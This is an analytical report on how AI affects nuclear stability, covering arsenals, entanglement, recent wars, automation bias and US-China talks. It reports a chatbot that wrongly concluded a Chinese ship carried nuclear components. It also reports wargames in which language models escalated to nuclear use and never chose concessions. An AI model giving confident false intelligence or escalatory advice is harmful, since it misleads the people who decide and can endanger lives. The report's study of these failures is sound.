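New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Lewis, an arms control scholar, compares the three largest arsenals, using American and Russian launcher totals from 2022, when the two countries last exchanged data.

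| Country | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | Warheads in stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 | 3,748 (2023) |
| Russia | 540 | about 4,600 |
| China | about 492 | more than 600 |

China's nuclear forces have changed the most. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at just over 200 warheads in 2020, and Lewis says it is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. A larger force makes a disarming strike on China much less likely to succeed. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each missile would have a 37% chance of destroying all of 100 missiles but only a 1.8% chance of destroying all of 400, roughly the number of land-based missiles China now deploys.

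China's growth therefore gives the United States less incentive to strike first but a stronger case for building more weapons. Lewis expects the United States to respond by putting more warheads on existing missiles and later adding more missiles, and he expects Russia to follow.

Launch postures have also shifted. Russia's 2024 policy allows nuclear use if Moscow receives reliable information that a massive air or missile attack is crossing its border. China has built early-warning satellites and radars, and a Chinese military text describes launching after confirming an enemy attack but before the warheads land. American policy also permits launch on warning, though a White House official said in 1997 that the practice was to wait for detonations. Pimpale suspects that all three governments would wait for at least one explosion.

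Fear of a disarming strike would produce these changes, but that is weak evidence that AI caused them. China's expansion was under way before today's AI systems existed, and accurate American missiles and missile defences had given Beijing reason to worry long before that. Prestige and the size of the other two arsenals may also matter. AI is more likely to have added to an existing fear than to have created it.

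Diplomacy has done little so far to reduce that fear. Russia offered to keep to the expired limits if the United States did, but Washington never formally answered. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

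Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three are already under that number, and satellites can count launchers without inspectors. The proposal also avoids a problem that Lieber and Press see in deeper cuts. Those cuts would leave an attacker with fewer targets while its sensors and non-nuclear weapons kept improving. But a cap on launchers would not limit the interceptors, submarine-hunting drones and targeting software that make governments doubt their launchers would survive.

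## Strikes that touch nuclear forces and their command networks

A conventional war can endanger a country's nuclear weapons even if its enemy isn't attempting a disarming first strike. Nuclear and conventional forces often share bases, satellites, radars and communication links, which strategists call entanglement. An attacker who destroys one of these to win a conventional battle may also weaken the defender's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the defender can't easily tell whether that was the aim.

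### How a conventional campaign reaches nuclear forces

The political scientist Barry Posen set out the problem in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. Posen examined NATO's plans for a conventional war against the Soviet Union. NATO aircraft would have attacked Soviet air defences to reach targets behind the front, opening gaps that nuclear bombers could also use. In the north, the US Navy planned to send submarines into the Barents Sea, where the Soviet Union kept many of its missile submarines. Soviet generals could have taken either operation for the start of an attack meant to destroy their nuclear forces.

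James Acton applied the idea to satellites and radars in a 2018 article, *Escalation Through Entanglement*. American early-warning satellites detect the heat of missile launches and help defences intercept both nuclear and conventional missiles. China or Russia would therefore have a good reason to attack these satellites in a conventional war. Washington might mistake such an attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. Even if it didn't, it might fear losing the sensors it would need to limit the damage from a later nuclear attack, and feel pressed to act before it lost them.

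Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) examines the opposite case, an American conventional attack on China. The United States would want to destroy Chinese submarines, air defences, command posts and missile units, some of which also serve China's nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Talmadge argues that, amid wartime pessimism, such losses could reasonably lead Beijing to fear that the United States was trying to disarm it. Limited nuclear use might then seem the least bad option, despite China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China's nuclear stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, which weakens her argument because the same losses would now remove a smaller share of it.

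### From a destroyed radar to a nuclear alert

Suppose a country has a radar that watches for ballistic missiles and also helps its air defences track aircraft. In a conventional war, the enemy destroys the radar so that its own aircraft can get through.

If a strike destroys the early-warning radar covering one direction from which nuclear missiles might come, the defenders' satellites may still report a launch from there, but no radar can confirm it. That makes it harder to rule out a faulty sensor. A missile from a submarine offshore might arrive in ten minutes, which leaves little time to check whether the warning is real.

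After an enemy strike on a radar, generals have to decide whether it was part of an ordinary air campaign or the start of a disarming attack. As a precaution, they send mobile missiles out of their garrisons, order submarines to sea and raise the alert level. The enemy's satellites, with software that flags launchers on the move, then detect the same activity that would precede a nuclear attack. The enemy takes the equally sensible precaution of raising its own alert, which seems to confirm the generals' fears.

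The loss of a radar that warns of nuclear attack should alarm a country's generals more if an enemy would rarely hit it in a conventional war. Suppose they initially put the chance that the enemy is planning a nuclear first strike at one in a thousand, and think an enemy planning one would hit the radar 90% of the time. If an enemy fighting only a conventional war would hit it 30% of the time, the attack should raise their estimate to 0.3%. If that enemy would hit it only 1% of the time, the estimate should rise to 8%. An attack on a radar that also supports conventional forces is therefore less alarming than one on a radar that only watches for nuclear missiles, because the enemy has a conventional reason for it. But the enemy will attack these shared radars more often, and the defenders lose their warning whatever the motive.

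Something like the start of this chain happened in May 2024, when Ukraine attacked Russian early-warning radars. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical" response and accused the United States of underestimating how serious it might be. Russia gave no public sign of raising its nuclear alert level. Ukraine has no nuclear missiles, so Moscow had little reason to fear that Ukraine would follow up with a nuclear strike.

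### Why networks invite a first strike

Militaries depend on shared networks to make their forces more effective. But the more a military gains from its satellites, data links and software, the more it loses if an enemy breaks them. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider called this the capability/vulnerability paradox in a 2019 article. It gives the enemy more reason to attack the networks early, and it gives the military that depends on them more reason to strike before that happens.

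In a simple model, two rivals are equally strong, and a working network multiplies each side's strength by m. Whoever strikes first breaks the other's network. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, so the side that strikes first wins with probability m/(m + 1) and the other side with probability 1/(m + 1).

| Strength with networks | Chance of winning if you strike first | Chance if the enemy does | Advantage of going first |
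|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 50% | 50% | None |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 times | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 3 times, but the victim keeps half the gain | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

In Fearon's theory, no peaceful split can hold if the advantage of going first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. If war costs each side 15% of what is at stake, peace can survive networks that multiply a force's strength by 1.5 but not networks that triple it. AI that makes a fragile network more valuable could therefore make peace harder to keep, even between rivals who remain equally strong. In the last row, most of the lost stability returns because forces can still fight fairly well without their networks. Spare satellites help, and so does training units to act without orders from headquarters.

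Real first strikes on networks have been less decisive than the model assumes. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's military relied on. Ukraine soon replaced them with Starlink, the American satellite internet service. The attack shows that states are tempted to strike networks first, but also that an attacker may overestimate what it will gain.

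### The stability-instability paradox

Secure nuclear arsenals should discourage rivals from starting a nuclear war. In a 1965 essay, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that they could also make smaller conflicts more likely. If both sides know that neither can win a nuclear war, each may start a limited fight, believing the other won't let it escalate.

*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) describes two interpretations of the paradox. On the more common "red-line" view, nuclear weapons limit how far any conflict can escalate, so small fights are nearly safe. On the "brinkmanship" view, there is no firm limit, and a government starts a small fight partly because the shared risk of losing control puts pressure on its opponent. Thomas Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

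If accurate weapons make small clashes more common, the extra clashes add almost no nuclear danger on the red-line view, but on the brinkmanship view the risk grows with each one. If each clash had a 0.5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the total risk over 50 years would be about 2.5% with one clash a decade and 22% with one a year.

Johnson favours the brinkmanship view and thinks AI-enabled weapons strengthen the case for it. They leave less time to reconsider, make battles more complex and create new misunderstandings between people and software. He also doubts that AI's benefits, such as better early warning, would make crises safer. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who said that better brakes don't make the game of chicken safer, because the drivers just go faster.

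Johnson's evidence is a fictional war in 2030. The United States and China have both rushed AI advisers into service before finishing their tests. A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel, and within an hour fake videos and cyberattacks are adding to the confusion. The crisis ends in a nuclear exchange. Johnson offers the story as an illustration, not a prediction. It shows how leaders could trust in a limit on escalation that doesn't exist, but it assumes that both governments have put AI into their nuclear command networks, so it can't show how likely that is. Real-world evidence on the paradox is also thin, because most case studies cover only two rivalries, the American-Soviet and the Indian-Pakistani.

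### A Chinese view

Some Chinese scholars had similar worries before the current wars. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, an essay from about 2019, Cuihong Cai expects AI to blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. Leaders are more willing to threaten an opponent with conventional weapons than with nuclear ones. If AI helps conventional weapons find nuclear missiles, an opponent under threat might give in, but it might also fire its missiles before it loses them. Cai thinks this affects China and Russia most, because they rely heavily on mobile missiles. She also expects unmanned weapons to reduce public pressure on governments, which might then fight over disputes they could have settled by negotiation.

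Cai sees some grounds for optimism. She thinks better surveillance could reassure rivals about each other's intentions. She also thinks countries can catch up in AI faster than they could in earlier industrial revolutions, which would help keep the great powers in balance.

More recent Chinese work still treats entanglement as a danger. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, points to a government white paper of November 2025, the first on arms control to devote a chapter to space, cyberspace and AI. But the Jamestown Foundation reports that China's move towards launching on warning gives it more reason to use AI to process early-warning data. China may therefore be taking on the kind of dependence Schneider warns about.

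### Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine

Russia has written its fear of conventional strikes into its nuclear policy. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the English text of a doctrine that President Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024. It lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, and three of them could apply to a conventional attack:

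- Russia has reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off in a "massive launch" and crossed its border.
- An enemy's actions affect important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.
- A conventional attack on Russia or Belarus creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The new doctrine treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which clearly describes Ukraine and its Western allies.

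These conditions allow nuclear use but don't require it, and the president decides. The doctrine doesn't define "massive". By Russia's own count, Ukraine sent more than 300 drones across the border in one night in March 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. PISM, a Polish research institute, had predicted this restraint in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*. It saw the revision as an attempt to frighten NATO governments and didn't think it made nuclear use in Ukraine more likely.

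An American attack would be harder for Moscow to dismiss. Some cruise missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and radar can't show which is on board. A wave of accurate conventional missiles might therefore look like a nuclear attack until it landed.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine tested the clause about nuclear infrastructure by attacking Russian air bases with 117 small drones. After some 18 months of preparation, its security service had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries. Near the bases, the cabin roofs opened and the drones took off. They sent video over Russia's mobile phone network to pilots in Ukraine, and software could take over if the signal dropped. The Ukrainians had trained the software on old Soviet aircraft in a museum to recognise bombers.

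Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including 34% of the bombers that launch Russia's cruise missiles. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four medium-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Of these, only the Tu-95MS counted towards New START limits. The table compares those seven with Russian totals from CSIS and Lewis, assuming that all heavy bombers carry the same number of warheads.

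| Part of Russia's long-range nuclear force | Total | Lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | about 65 | 7 | 11% |
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 540 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Strategic warheads those bombers could carry | 2,832 | about 63 | 2.2% |

After Ukraine attacked Russian air bases, Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of a rival's nuclear forces sends risk levels "way up", according to Meduza's *Trump's special envoy warns Ukraine's 'bold attack' on Russian air bases* (2025). But Russia made almost no nuclear threats. Ryabkov urged Washington and London to prevent further escalation, Putin told Trump that he would respond, and CSIS saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture. Russia then attacked Kyiv with 400 drones and 40 missiles, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*.

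One reason for the restraint is that the attack barely weakened Russia's ability to retaliate. Another is that Russia had spent years using its bombers to launch ordinary cruise missiles at Syria and Ukraine. Starchak (2025) argues in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that this had in practice made them conventional weapons. Ukraine also used its own drones, and CSIS found that Moscow reacts more strongly when it sees Western involvement in an attack. In November 2024, after Ukraine used Western missiles against targets in Russia, Moscow fired a new ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads.

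The attack supports part of both the optimists' and the pessimists' case. Cheap, accurate drones made a dangerous strike possible, since Ukraine could hardly have reached bombers in Siberia without them. But the strike stayed limited partly because it was so precise. It destroyed aircraft, and Russia reported no casualties at the bases it admitted Ukraine had hit.

The effects may take years to appear. Starchak estimates that Russia will need at least seven years to replace the lost bombers, and that it may compensate by strengthening its missiles or submarines. Without New START, inspectors cannot check whether it does. He also warns that missile submarines in port could be attacked next. One such submarine may carry far more warheads than the seven bombers did, so its loss would test Russian restraint much more severely.

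### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, whereas only Russia does in its war with Ukraine. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites it described as militant camps, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and said it had not targeted military bases. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, though the two governments dispute how many.

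Both sides soon sent large numbers of drones, and India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. On 10 May India fired cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return. India later said it had hit 11 bases. Malkasian and Constantino (2025), in *Nuclear Powers, Conventional Wars*, call the four-day conflict the most intense combat between the two countries since 1999.

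One of the bases, Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, lies close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India may have chosen it only because it is an important transport base, but Pakistan couldn't be sure. That morning Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. The Indian air force also denied rumours that India had hit a nuclear storage site near another base, Sargodha.

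A ceasefire followed later that day, after American officials called both governments. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that the fear of nuclear war brings outside powers in quickly, but India insists that the two militaries agreed to the ceasefire directly. Both sides could claim success, since India had hit the bases and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets.

This case supports the pessimists more than the attack on the bombers does. On the first night, accuracy helped India keep its strikes limited. But within four days India had gone from striking militant buildings to striking airfields, one of them next to a nuclear headquarters. India's responses have also grown with each crisis. In 2016 it sent soldiers a short distance across the line that divides Kashmir, in 2019 it bombed one site inside Pakistan, and in 2025 it struck across the country. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute sees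 the 2025 fighting as a sign that nuclear rivals believe they still have room to fight. The stability-instability paradox predicts this belief, though angrier domestic politics in India could also explain part of the trend.

### The reply that nothing happened

Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, thinks the attack on the bombers should reassure people. He argues that analysts have long exaggerated the danger that conventional strikes on nuclear forces will lead to nuclear war, an idea he calls "empirically unsupported". Other cases support his argument, since Russia barely reacted when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in 2023, and Israel made no nuclear threats after Iran attacked its Dimona reactor in March 2026.

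The record shows that not every strike on a nuclear asset brings a nuclear response, but it includes few cases. If there had been ten such strikes, each with a 5% chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of them did. At those odds, a government that repeated such strikes every year for decades would be taking an enormous risk.

The cases also leave out the situation that worries Posen, Acton and Talmadge most, in which the target fears that a disarming nuclear attack could follow the strikes. Ukraine and Iran couldn't have launched such an attack, and India would have struggled to. The United States might be able to launch one against China, or at least Beijing might think so, which would make the same damage to a radar much more frightening. Massa partly agrees, since he thinks a government might use nuclear weapons to stop a campaign that was destroying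 a large share of its arsenal.

Battlefield losses have also strained nuclear restraint. In autumn 2022, as Russian troops were losing ground, the Biden administration seriously feared that Putin would use a battlefield nuclear weapon. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, his generals' advice and pressure from China and India helped stop him. Nobody can count on the same advice and pressure in a war between the United States and China, where outside powers would have less influence.

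The essay proposes that governments pledge not to attack each other's civilian or military nuclear facilities. India and Pakistan already have a narrower agreement, under which they exchange lists of nuclear facilities every New Year's Day. It did not protect Nur Khan, because Nur Khan is an ordinary air base near a nuclear headquarters. A pledge between the United States, Russia and China would face a larger version of this problem. To reduce the danger of entanglement, it would have to protect satellites and radars that also guide conventional missiles, so each government would have to agree not to attack some of the most valuable targets in a conventional war.

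## Machine errors, speed and escalation by accident

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Commanders had received a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials called the operation off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

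### How a chatbot's answer reached commanders

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the cargo included nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made the claim look like conventional intelligence.

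Before the boarding began, officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the error, and the ship sailed on. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, two of whom described the preparations to board. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was really carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), didn't say where it was going. It's also unclear why officials rechecked the intelligence. The safeguards worked, though very late, if a routine check caught the mistake, but the next false report may get through if one person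 just happened to be suspicious.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. China and the United States settled the 2001 collision near Hainan without fighting, even though a Chinese pilot died. A boarding in 2026 could still have gone worse, because American forces were already fighting nearby and the crew might have resisted.

### Why people trust a machine that is wrong

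Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested it with simulated flying tasks. Volunteers with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid didn't flag. Many also followed its wrong advice even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

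The bias can be fatal. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile, and the soldiers had very little time to question it. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down an American jet and killed its pilot.

Months before the ship incident, Clark, a statistician and former intelligence officer with special operations units, warned in *The Dangers of Overreliance* (2025) about depending too heavily on language models. Training may reduce that risk. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew a lot. But militaries that adopt the software quickly will have many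 users who know only a little.

Faster analysis can also let more errors through, because reviewers have less time to check each report. Suppose analysts write 1,000 reports a month, 1% contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 95% of the errors. One bad report then gets through every two months on average. If AI lets the analysts write 10,000 reports a month with the same error rate, and the same reviewers, with a tenth of the time for each report, catch only 80% of the errors, 20 bad reports get through every month.

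### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations were terrible because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

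Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so people still disagree about how close the world came to war. If he had passed on the alarm as genuine, officers above him might have waited for the radars too. But his reasons for doubt show what a person needs to catch a machine's error. He knew the system's weaknesses, he had a second source of evidence, and the alarm looked odd.

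An American false alarm four years earlier was harder to recognise as false. On 9 November 1979, screens at several command centres showed a massive Soviet attack because a training exercise, designed to look like a real attack, had got into the live warning system. Officers discovered the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly, none of which had detected a launch.

The false report about the Chinese ship resembled the 1979 alarm more than the 1983 one, because nothing about it looked odd. Officials found the error in both the ship report and the 1979 alarm by going back to the original data. Commanders have less reason to make that check when a report doesn't disclose a chatbot's role.

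AI could also weaken the check that Petrov relied on. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same night only once in a million nights. If a single program merges their data into one verdict and gives a false alarm of its own on one night in 1,000, an officer who sees only the verdict will get a false alarm about once every 1,000 nights. Even a program more accurate than either sensor could give the officer more false alarms than checking the two sensors separately.

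### Fewer minutes to decide

According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), countries have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to confirm a nuclear attack and choose a response, but hypersonic glide weapons could cut this to less than ten. After a rocket launches them, these weapons steer through the air, so they can avoid sensors and get much closer to their targets before being detected.

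Missiles launched from submarines near the coast already left defenders about as little time as glide weapons do, and satellites can detect the launch of a glide weapon's rocket as well as any other. The defender mostly loses early confirmation by radar, but that was one of the things Petrov relied on.

To see why a few minutes matter, suppose each check takes three minutes and exposes half of the false alarms that earlier checks missed.

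| Time available | Length of each check | Number of checks | False alarms that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 | 3% |
| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 | 25% |
| 6 minutes | 90 seconds | 4 | 6% |

Cutting the time from 15 minutes to 6 makes a false alarm eight times as likely to survive the checks. The last row shows the optimists' reply, that software would offset most of this increase if it halved the time each check takes. AI could therefore reduce the danger of false alarms if governments use it to check warnings, but increase that danger if they use it mainly to attack sooner.

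People also reason worse when rushed. AI Frontiers points out that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days. Several of President Kennedy's advisers initially wanted to bomb the missile sites, but he had six days to deliberate before he announced a naval blockade instead.

### Two automated systems reacting to each other

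In April 2011 the price of a biology book on Amazon, *The Making of a Fly*, reached more than $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen found that one bookseller's software set its price at 1.27 times a competitor's, while the competitor's software set its own at 0.998 times the first. Neither rule was absurd by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27% each round, so the prices doubled roughly every three rounds.

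Military systems could fall into the same pattern. If one navy's software sends 1.2 drones to meet every drone that approaches and its rival's sends 1.1, the number in the area grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 each round and is 16 times as large after ten rounds. If the factors were 0.9 and 1.05, their product would be below 1 and the encounter would die down. Ten rounds of growth would give officers ten days to notice if each round took a day, but only ten minutes if each took a minute.

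Neither navy can discover the danger by testing only its own software, because the outcome depends on the product of both factors. According to AI Frontiers, rival military AIs are likely to meet for the first time in a real confrontation, because governments won't reveal what their systems can do.

A navy can stop such a loop by capping the number of drones its software may send, or by requiring an officer to approve each increase. Financial markets use automatic pauses. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes, a five-second halt in an important futures market helped end the fall. But an exchange can stop everybody's trading at once. Nobody has that power over two rival navies, so each would have to pause by itself and trust the other to do the same.

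Nobody has publicly reported a spiral of this kind between two armed forces. The nearest thing to evidence comes from experiments in which AI models play rival governments.

### Language models in nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises at King's College London, played by three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players acted as leaders of invented nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War, one with better technology and the other with a larger army.

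In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then secretly chose what it would really do from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. A rule for accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened.

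At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options for concessions. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

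GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances, compared with one of six in games without a deadline. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint and failed to predict the change. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. He adds that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so he can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

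Models used nuclear weapons at least once in 95% of games, but headlines made it sound as if they chose them 95% of the time. The games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so a steady 17% chance of nuclear use in each turn would be enough to produce the 95% figure.

Earlier experiments had similar results. According to Payne, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simpler conflict games. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated American-Chinese crisis, and that changes in the scenario's wording strongly affected the models.

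Prompt wording still mattered with newer models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about Greenland's sovereignty played by eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more often after prompts that emphasised coercion, while reminders of norms strongly reduced escalation.

### What the games leave out

Payne's rules favour aggression. In each turn, territory shifts towards the side that escalated more, so a side that concedes while its opponent presses on automatically loses ground. A side wins outright once its advantage is large enough. Under the rules, an all-out nuclear strike leads to mutual destruction only if both sides choose it in the same turn. Real leaders would expect to lose cities even if they struck first. A model that avoided nuclear weapons in this game would often have been playing badly, so the lack of concessions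 is weak evidence of what the same model would advise in a real crisis.

Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

AI Frontiers' main objection to this line of research is that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and wouldn't hand over the most important decision of their lives, or follow a machine's advice against their own view. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none for nuclear decisions.

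This is a good reason not to treat the games as forecasts of government behaviour. But the ship incident suggests that AI can still mislead people who make decisions themselves. The commanders didn't hand their decision over to AI, but they based it on a false statement from a chatbot. Having confident leaders doesn't prevent this, because they may not know which of their facts came from a machine.

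The experiments are most useful for testing models as advisers. If mentioning a deadline can change whether a model recommends restraint or attack, an officer who words a question carelessly could get dangerous advice. The experiments don't show how often the officer would follow it. Finding out would take war games in which people make the decisions, some with a model's advice and some without.

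### Reasons for confidence

Militaries have strong reasons to want software that works. A system that sends troops to board the wrong ship wastes scarce aircraft, and one that shoots at friendly jets kills its own side. Commanders stop trusting systems that fail like this, just as Ukraine's army stopped using Excalibur shells. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people did catch the mistake in the ship incident.

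This incentive is weaker for rare errors. Soldiers learn within days that a shell misses, but a warning system might work for decades before it fails in a crisis. Competition also works against the incentive. Schuler notes that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Different parts of the military still use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

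The risk is lower where nuclear weapons are directly involved. No nuclear power says it will let a machine decide to launch. An American defence law for 2025 calls for a person to stay in the loop on nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because Petrov's satellites, and the chatbot that misread the ship's cargo, only supplied information.

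### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to AI Frontiers, the agreement was easy to reach because neither would have considered anything else. The statement still gave each government a public commitment to hold the other to. But it covers only the final decision, so a leader who launched because of a false warning would not be breaking it.

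A broader agreement followed in September 2026, when Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts, which both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

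The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so much depends on what officials do next (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is unclear whether the talks took place before the month ended.

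Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Such steps could reduce tension and the risk of escalation that neither side wants. Lonergan distinguishes them from arms control because they don't slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms.

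She thinks both governments have a reason to take part. They compete fiercely over AI, but both worry about its role in nuclear decisions, and in 2021 China warned in an official paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. The Soviet Union and the United States had a similar mix of motives when they set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and when they promised in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could start a war.

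A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident would add another problem, because admitting that a system had failed would reveal a weakness to a rival. The country making the call might also not know yet that its software was at fault. In the ship incident, American officials learned of the chatbot's error only when they examined the report.

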